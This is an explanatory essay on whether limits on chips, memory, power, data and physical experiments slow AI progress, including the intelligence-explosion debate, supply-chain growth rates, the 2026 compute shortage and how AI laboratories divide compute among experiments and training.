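# Do limits on computing, data and physical testing slow AI progress?

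## The argument from scarce resources and the reply to it

To improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems, developers need chips, electricity, data, researchers and time to run experiments. Writers on technology have disagreed for many years about how tightly these needs limit progress. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems do part of the research behind their own successors. Some forecasters expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each AI system designs a better one and machine abilities far surpass human ones within a short time. Others reply that thinking is not the only scarce resource, and that even a very clever AI researcher would still have to wait for chips, data and test results.

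### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Work on a new one begins with ideas, such as a different structure for the neural network, a different training procedure, or a better way to choose or produce data. The scarce resource at this stage is skilled attention. People once supplied all of it, but AI systems now supply a growing share.

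Researchers then test the ideas on small models, where a failure wastes little. At this stage they start to use *compute*, the amount of calculation that chips do, counted in arithmetic operations. A typical test trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares the two. Testing takes calendar time as well as chips, since the design of the next test often depends on the result of the last. To judge whether a gain will carry over to a large model, developers rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 in this way from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much compute.

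The large training run comes next, and for a language model its main phase is pretraining. The training algorithm runs the network on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. Pretraining a top model can occupy large data centres continuously for several months. It uses more chips and power at one time than any other step, and it uses most of the data.

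After pretraining, a network can imitate text but do little else reliably. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, until it behaves as a useful assistant or agent. Forethought described this phase in 2025 as far shorter than pretraining, but growing longer and contributing more of a model's abilities. It requires chips, good tasks and reliable ways to grade them, and both the tasks and the grading methods are scarcer than ordinary text. Finally, developers test the model for ability and safety. Testing takes some compute, much expert time, and days or weeks to complete, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are bad.

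Three uses of compute recur throughout the debate. *Training compute* is the operations used in the training run that produces a released model. *Experiment compute* is the operations used to test ideas before and around that run. *Inference compute* is the operations used to run a finished model, whether for customers or as an AI researcher. All three use the same stock of chips, so a company that gives more to one has less for the others. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If such copies could do research, a company would suddenly have a very large research staff, but running them would use chips that its experiments also need.

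### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument from scarce resources has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI, and in the sciences that AI might speed up, takes experiments and physical inputs such as chips, power and data.
2. These inputs are finite, and many of them come slowly.
3. More intelligence does not remove the need for them.
4. So their scarcity will hold progress back, even when AI does the research.

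Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, stated the first premise in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". Enthusiasts expected such a machine to work out how to design artificial proteins within hours, order them from laboratories by email and have working nanotechnology in two days. Kelly thinks they confuse intelligence with work, and he uses "thinkism" for the belief that anyone can solve a problem by thinking about it hard enough. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the data, which has to come from experiments.

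Kelly supports the second premise with the example of living things. Experiments on them take days, months or years, and researchers cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulation is only a limited help, because researchers must still check the simulated cell against a real one, at the real cell's speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and extends it to hardware, materials science, anything that involves communicating with people, and even existing software. He adds that experiments often have to come in sequence, each building on the last, so a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

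The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan identifies a different slow input, experience in ordinary workplaces. In slides for a talk, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. The slides give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers must wait for that experience to build up, and customers may not want to bear a system's mistakes while it learns.

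The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Kelly defends it with an example from particle physics, arguing that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, defends the premise for AI itself in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned about such an explosion, answered within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. Chollet compares a mind to one part of a factory line, where speeding up the conveyor belt alone does not raise output. He argues that once one part of a system begins to improve itself, other parts become bottlenecks, meaning inputs whose shortage limits output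 however much the rest grows. He writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which implies that better brains would do little to speed it up.

Chollet's evidence is the history of science. He argues that physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades, although the world put far more people and money into research. He had summed this up in a 2012 essay as linear progress despite exponential investment. He attributes the pattern partly to problems of coordination. As knowledge grows, each researcher takes longer to train and covers a narrower field, and the parts of a larger system have more trouble working together.

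Amodei gives the premise its most careful form. Economists ask what one more worker or machine would add to output, and the answer depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence, and lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful:

- the speed of the outside world, which covers the slow experiments described above;
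- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, since some systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits;
- physical laws, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

The three authors draw conclusions of different strength from these premises. Chollet expects self-improving systems to advance linearly or level off. Kelly denies only that results will be instant. He has no doubt that a very capable AI would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly. Amodei rejects both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first and much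 less later, as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. Some of his evidence comes from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general, a delay Amodei attributes to the lack of a good idea.

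Amodei also thinks that AI that builds better AI will matter less than people imagine, because the gains from extra intelligence shrink as other inputs run short. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* quotes that passage and disagrees, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the limits he lists.

### The reply

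Most people who reject the argument accept that the inputs are scarce. They reply that machine learning has advanced quickly even though chips and data have always been limited and experiments have always been slow, and that limits alone therefore cannot show that progress will be slow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gives the general form of this reply in the institute's answer to Chollet. The world economy also depends on many inputs, any of which could have held back its growth, yet it has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky infers that every necessary input has either kept up or been replaced, because smart agents "will try to deliberately bypass these bottlenecks and often succeed". He accepts that recent science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, but he blames human institutions and would not expect a single machine mind to have the same problem.

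The record for machine learning is more specific. Forethought bases its forecast on measurements of past software gains, and estimates that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. Laboratories made those gains with limited chips and training runs that lasted for months. But Forethought also notes that the supply of compute was growing fast throughout the period, and that larger experiments may have produced many of the discoveries. The record therefore does not settle what would happen if compute stopped growing, and much of the later argument depends on that question.

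Yudkowsky's other objection is that AI's need for some experience or experiment doesn't show that it needs a lot. He asks readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access to computers, but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000. He guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. Neither figure is based on measurement, but they show that Yudkowsky agrees with the other side that most of the extra thinking speed would be wasted. He disputes only that the remaining speedup would be small.

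The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also concedes that very fast thinkers would end up waiting for experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares this to a shopping trip with two hours of riding to and from the shop on horseback and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but the whole trip only falls from three hours to an hour and 12 minutes, which is two and a half times as fast.

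The site disagrees with Kelly over the third premise. It argues that thinking can reduce the amount of testing needed. A good reasoner may find the answer in old data, swap a slow test for a quick one, run many rough tests side by side, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. The site's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. People relieved a bottleneck by working on it, but the project still took 13 years.

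Cotra gives Narayanan a similar answer, arguing that if AI systems can transfer what they learn from games, computer code and simulations, where practice is easy to get, they will need much less practice in offices and on roads. Narayanan agrees that successful transfer would be evidence against a speed limit, so this is one of the few disagreements in the debate where both sides have named evidence that could settle it.

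The argument also depends on what the scarce resources are supposed to slow. Kelly's examples are cures, fusion power and nanotechnology, which AI might help to make. Chollet writes about the improvement of AI itself, which takes place mostly inside computers. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, treats these as separate questions. On the evidence so far, the group finds it plausible that AI would get much better very quickly once AI research is fully automated, or at least it finds no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent this. It thinks almost nobody has worked out how soon any particular new physical technology would follow.

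### What "slowed" can mean

Both sides say that resources slow progress, or do not, and the word covers at least three different claims.

One version of the argument is that a given resource allows progress only up to a ceiling. In a passage quoted in the overview *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argues that a computer that designed faster computers might speed up improvement for a while, but that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and all of these are limited. The overview responds that the physical limits are real but lie very far above human intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the argument makes a mistake he calls "bounded, therefore harmless", since something can be limited and still dangerous, as a supernova is.

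The *pace* claim is that more of the resource would make progress faster today. Amodei's example of planes and pilots illustrates it, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it for compute. AI companies would not buy so many chips if they thought otherwise.

The *acceleration* claim is the strongest. It holds that a shortage of the resource would stop progress from speeding up, even if AI systems did the research and kept getting better at it. Chollet makes this claim, but Kelly, who expects AI to speed up discovery, does not. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup doesn't refute the claim, because progress could jump once to a higher speed and then not speed up any further.

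The pace claim can be true when the acceleration claim is false, though people often infer the second from the first. A toy model from Forethought gives an example. A company owns a fixed set of chips, just enough to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Later ideas are harder to find, so each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before.

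| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

If the company had owned twice as many chips, it would have started with two AI researchers and finished every doubling in half the time, so the pace claim is true. But the acceleration claim is false, because the company's progress keeps speeding up even though it never buys more chips. Progress may still hit a ceiling, since software can presumably get only so much out of a fixed set of chips.

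If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the outcome reverses. The company needs 2, 6 and 18 papers, and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down on the same chips, and only new hardware or an easier source of ideas could make it speed up again. Whether the acceleration claim is true therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the research force grows, which cannot be inferred from the scarcity of chips alone.

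In the toy model, AI researchers also write papers without running any experiments and use each improvement at once, without months of training first. Real laboratories need both experiments and training, and Forethought considers these serious obstacles that would slow progress, though it doubts they would prevent acceleration altogether. Training time matters most for the extreme version of the forecast, in which progress approaches infinity by a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If every new generation of AI takes, say, three months to train, improvement can still accelerate, because each generation may bring a larger gain than the last, but it cannot approach infinity by a definite date.

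## How fast the supply of chips, power and data centres can grow

In Forethought's toy model, the company never buys another chip. Real AI companies buy hardware as fast as they can get it. Although a new chip factory takes years to build, the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last and because AI companies outbid phone and computer makers for space in existing factories. Outbidding other buyers stops adding to growth once AI has most of that space, and in 2026 some of it had nearly run out.

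### From silicon to a working data centre

An AI chip begins as a disc of silicon, called a wafer. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits on the wafer, which is then cut into the logic dies that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS estimates that building a new fab takes two to four years. Epoch AI estimates four to five years, including permits and preparation. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML.

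TSMC makes the newest AI chips on its 3-nanometre production lines. These ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025, and at or above 100 percent from the end of that year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Customers have booked all its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as the whole output of an Arizona fab where construction had not started. *台积电法说会* (TSMC's earnings call), by 张 (Zhang), reports that the company said in October 2026 that it had nearly 20 plants under construction. New 3-nanometre fabs are due to start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter. Two more, in Taiwan and Japan, are due to start in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting older 5-nanometre equipment.

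Until those plants open, making more AI chips mostly means making fewer chips for other products. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and could take 86 percent in 2027. Moving a quarter of the smartphone share to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips, but that would be a one-time gain.

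An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from different factories and consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in quantity. It uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, so every increase in production substantially reduces the supply for laptops and phones. Prices of some standard memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chips at the end of that year. New memory fabs take years to build, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

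TSMC then joins the logic and memory on one base, a step called advanced packaging. This was the tightest limit in 2023. TSMC greatly expanded its packaging capacity, and by the spring of 2026 SemiAnalysis considered it tight but easing. But in July TSMC described that capacity as "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In September its finance chief told investors that capacity was still short and that TSMC was sending some of the work to other firms, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *台積：長期毛利率56%有信心*.

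Finished chips need a data centre, and Epoch AI says one that holds hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, though Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Even the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition and lawsuits can add to that time. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* cites a count of $156 billion of American projects that they blocked or delayed in 2025.

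The largest data centres also need more than a gigawatt of electricity. Big American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects two to three years for AI projects, whose owners will pay to remove delays. Many developers now install their own generators instead of relying on the grid. CNAS calls power the most common limit on new AI computing in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI executives were saying that chips had replaced power as the limit, though Microsoft had still named energy a few months earlier.

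Before it builds more fabs, TSMC sends staff to American data centres to check the construction and the power supply. In October it reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has reason to check carefully, since its new factories would sit idle if the sites were not ready, but it was presumably visiting its best customers. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum the same month were more pessimistic about the United States as a whole, citing power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding.

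The tightest limit moved from packaging to power to chips and memory within about three years. Money and effort loosened each limit, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that people get round bottlenecks, but another took its place each time, which fits Chollet's claim that new bottlenecks replace old ones. The next may be ordinary processors, which AI agents use to coordinate tasks with many steps. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one ordinary processor for every AI chip, compared with one for every twelve for chatbots.

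### Growth rates and doubling times

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubled about every seven months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3). The same formula converts Epoch AI's other yearly growth estimates into doubling times.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia chips, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
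| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| New computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

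The second and third rows differ because one describes the stock of chips and the other describes the additions to it. Suppose companies buy one unit of computing in the first year, and each year after that buy 2.5 times as much as the year before. The stock at the end of each of the first four years is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units. Its annual growth falls from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold to 2.6-fold, and approaches 2.5-fold.

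The real stock has followed a similar path. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in volume after the success of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI finds they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest yearly growth in capacity at 2.6-fold. The 3.3-fold average therefore overstates growth in late 2026, though 2.6-fold is still faster than the longer Nvidia trend.

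The two data-centre rows differ because chips are becoming more energy-efficient. If the largest site's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and its electrical power grows 2.3-fold, computing power per watt must rise by about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI finds the same rate when it measures the chips themselves.

Training compute has grown fastest, at a rate Epoch AI estimates to be fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval from fourfold to sixfold. The estimate is less certain for recent models, because companies publish little about them and some used less compute than outsiders had thought. Even at fourfold a year, the compute used in training runs grew faster than the stock of chips they ran on.

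### Why investors do not order everything at once

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will put money into AI in steps, and that the steps will get longer. Some economic models imply that if more computing makes better AI and new factories take years, a company might do best to order everything it will ever want today. Under one of these models, GATE, the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious.

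Large data centres are extremely expensive, and the returns are uncertain. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a site a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who overestimated demand would lose most of that money. A tenfold expansion is safer because the investor can see how much revenue it brings in before deciding on the next. But investors must wait for each expansion to be finished before they can judge demand this way, and larger orders take longer to fill.

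| What the order requires | Size of investment | Years until use |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a fab | about $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced fab | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

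Epoch AI summarises these figures as about a year of delay for each tenfold increase. Its example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and had been increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the growing delays, Epoch AI expects OpenAI to reach that amount around 2035.

The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI says the true delay per tenfold step may be half as long. A company can shorten the delay by applying for permits before it has the money, or by paying to move faster, as xAI did. If benchmarks became good predictors of revenue, investors could fund the next product without waiting for the previous one. The table is still useful as a list of the obstacles a buyer faces at each size, and by 2026 the largest AI companies had reached its bottom rows.

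AI companies face a smaller version of the same gamble every year. They often have to buy server capacity before they know how many customers they will have (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). If they buy too much, they lose money, and if they buy too little, their customers leave.

Chip makers' caution did more than anything else to cause the shortage of 2026. During the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed double orders to be sure of getting chips, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants. In memory, repeated gluts have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. So when demand for AI took off, TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. Between 2024 and 2026, the five largest cloud companies tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion,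 according to the Hindustan Times, while about 50 of their hardware suppliers raised theirs by half.

Suppliers have since begun to catch up. TSMC plans to spend a record $60 to $64 billion in 2026, and Zhang reports forecasts of $75 to $90 billion for 2027. Little of this spending produces chips immediately. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that spending across the supply chain comes to about a trillion dollars a year, and that much of it is preparation for later years.

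### How training can outgrow the stock of chips

If the world's stock of computing power grows threefold each year, training compute can grow fivefold each year only by taking a larger share of that stock. A company can increase the share its training uses by giving more of its own chips to training or by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI expected in 2025 that companies could keep growing their largest training runs faster than their total compute for another one or two years. This cannot last long because the largest run takes up a growing share of the total. For example, if a company's largest run uses 20 percent of its compute and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.2-fold, the run will need 45 percent of the total after one year and more than all of it after two.

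The 2.2-fold figure understates the growth of OpenAI's total computing, because it is based on spending and a dollar buys more computing every year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates growth of about fourfold a year from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. At that rate, the made-up company could keep going for about seven years.

But OpenAI could quadruple its compute only because it took a larger share of the world's. You measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the compute then running worldwide. The five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else, so the leaders could still increase their share.

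The leading companies can also grow only so far by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If the top two hold 20 percent today and quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they will hold 40 percent in about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. He does not predict a halt, because the stock of chips would grow for years even with flat spending, and companies can train new models on the chips they have.

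Money may run short before chips do, but it had not done so by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By then, the cloud companies were on course to spend more on new capacity than their businesses brought in, so they will rely more on lenders.

### The shortage of 2026

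The clearest sign of the shortage is that old chips have become more expensive to rent. Rental prices for a chip normally fall each year as better ones arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of one-year contracts for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The price fell to $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40 percent to $2.35 by March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some were subletting parts of the clusters they rented.

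Rental prices for AI chips kept rising after new data centres opened over the summer. On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its price for renting an H100 without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Prices for newer chips have risen more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

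Demand jumped in the first months of the year, mainly because of AI agents that write software. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months, which no supplier had planned for. In March the company tightened its usage limits at busy hours, and in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant on 20 April. Google could make fewer of its own AI chips than planned because it had not reserved enough factory capacity.

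Some descriptions of the shortage are too exaggerated to use as measurements. In February, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a Google product for developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day (PC Gamer, *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*). Even at one percent a day, the gap would grow 38-fold in a year.

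The best-known product to close during the compute shortage was Sora, OpenAI's video app, which had gone viral after its launch the previous autumn. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March (AP, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026), and its statement to Engadget mentioned growing demand for compute (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). The shortage made Sora more expensive to keep, but the app would probably have survived if it had been profitable. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that it seems to have used a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that it had fallen behind its rivals. The week before the announcement, OpenAI's head of applications had told staff that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026).

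### Whether customers or research went short

How much a computing shortage slows AI progress depends on what a company cuts. If it cuts experiments or training, its next model will probably be late. If it limits customers' use instead, it loses revenue now but need not delay the model.

CNAS lists the options for a company short of compute: tighter limits, higher prices, worse service, less research or smaller models. Nearly all the known cases from 2026 come from the first half of that list. Companies also rationed compute less visibly by sending easy questions to cheaper models, an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI closed Sora to the public but kept the research team, which went on to work on simulating the physical world for robots.

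According to SemiAnalysis, the big AI companies rent huge clusters on four- or five-year contracts, while much of the demand for one-year contracts comes from other buyers. Prices jumped for the one-year contracts, so the leading laboratories had secured much of their compute before the rise. University researchers had not, and CNAS warns that rising prices may shut them out. The American government's programme to give them computing has $30 million for 2026, about one dollar for every $23,000 that the big cloud companies plan to invest.

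This evidence is biased, because customers complain in public when they hit a limit, while outsiders don't hear about the experiments a company did not run. At least one case also looks different. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. It may pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. xAI had built Colossus to train its own Grok models, but it was building a larger site for itself and rented this one to a competitor that had more customers than it could serve. Customers and small buyers probably bore most of the visible shortage, and the leading companies' researchers probably got less computing power than they wanted but more than the year before.

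### What forecasters had expected

The most consequential forecasts from before 2025 were the chip makers' own, and they were too low. TSMC and the memory companies decided in 2023 and 2024 how much capacity the world would have in 2026, and the shortage reflects how far they underestimated demand. Investors and chip makers also reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Two years later, the world was spending nearly $1 trillion a year on it.

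H100 rental prices were also higher than expected. Until late 2025, most of the market expected them to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

Forecasts of the stock of chips did better. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implies about 20 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of chips sold by then is also about 20 million. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it is now slightly ahead of the forecast.

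Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of computing, but this has not clearly happened. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI had based its example on slower growth, of 2.2 times. Epoch AI sees some sign that additions to computing capacity worldwide have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips began to appear in the sales figures.

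## How computing limits experiments inside AI laboratories

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That budget has to cover its customers' use, the training of new models and the research that comes before training. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of the models it released.

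### From a proposal to the final run

Suppose a researcher at an AI company proposes a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. The researcher, or increasingly an AI agent, codes it and compares it with the usual one on a pair of small models. Chips are rarely the obstacle at this stage. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a report on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them. Developers find most of their bugs at this stage.

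If the result looks promising, the researcher repeats the comparison with ten times the compute, and then with a hundred times. At this stage, the researcher has to compete for chips with colleagues who are testing many other ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges give roughly 210 million chip-hours. A test at a thousandth of that scale would use 1,000 chips for nine days and, at $2 per chip per hour, cost a little over $400,000. Comparing the new optimizer with the existing one takes two such runs.

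The researcher then fits a scaling law to each method's results and extends both curves to the size of the planned model. A made-up example shows why one small test isn't enough. In the table below, "excess error" is the part of a model's error that more compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this error by 20 percent with the usual optimizer and 22 percent with the new one, but the new one starts out 5 percent worse.

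| Compute per run | Excess error, usual optimizer | Excess error, new optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first test) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 (final run) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The new optimizer looks like a failure after the first test, and after the third the two are level. Only the trend suggests that the new one will end up about 10 percent better. The third pair of runs uses nine tenths of all the compute spent on testing, yet if chance alone can move a result by 2 percent, the researcher still cannot be sure that the curves will cross.

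The opposite mistake can do more harm. If the company already used the second optimizer and tried the first in a small test, it would see a gain of about 5 percent, but switching would make the final model worse.

Some methods do nothing for small models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on models of that size could have dropped it. Researchers can partly avoid this by looking for the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, but they have to learn from experience what that scale is.

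An idea that passes these tests goes into "derisking runs", the trial runs developers use to prepare for the final one. Developers may still leave it out of the final run. A risky idea that fails costs more in a larger run, so the leading companies may prefer proven methods, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Chips are therefore scarcest in the middle of the process, where each test needs a lot of compute and there are too many tests to run at once. One interviewee said in 2024 that experiments were already backlogged waiting for compute. AI agents that write code faster mostly speed up the first stage, so they lengthen the backlog unless they also help to choose better ideas.

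### How laboratories divide their compute

The 90 percent estimate rests on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI's spending for the year included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was part of a larger research cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research. It added this to the training compute, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. It then estimated that renting chips for the final training runs of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models that OpenAI released or announced in about a year would cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total.

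The other $4.5 billion paid for testing ideas, but also for basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. The figures are rough, since the documents included forecasts for the last months of 2024. But the finding that final runs were a minority of the spending is fairly safe, because even at the top of all Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion to train.

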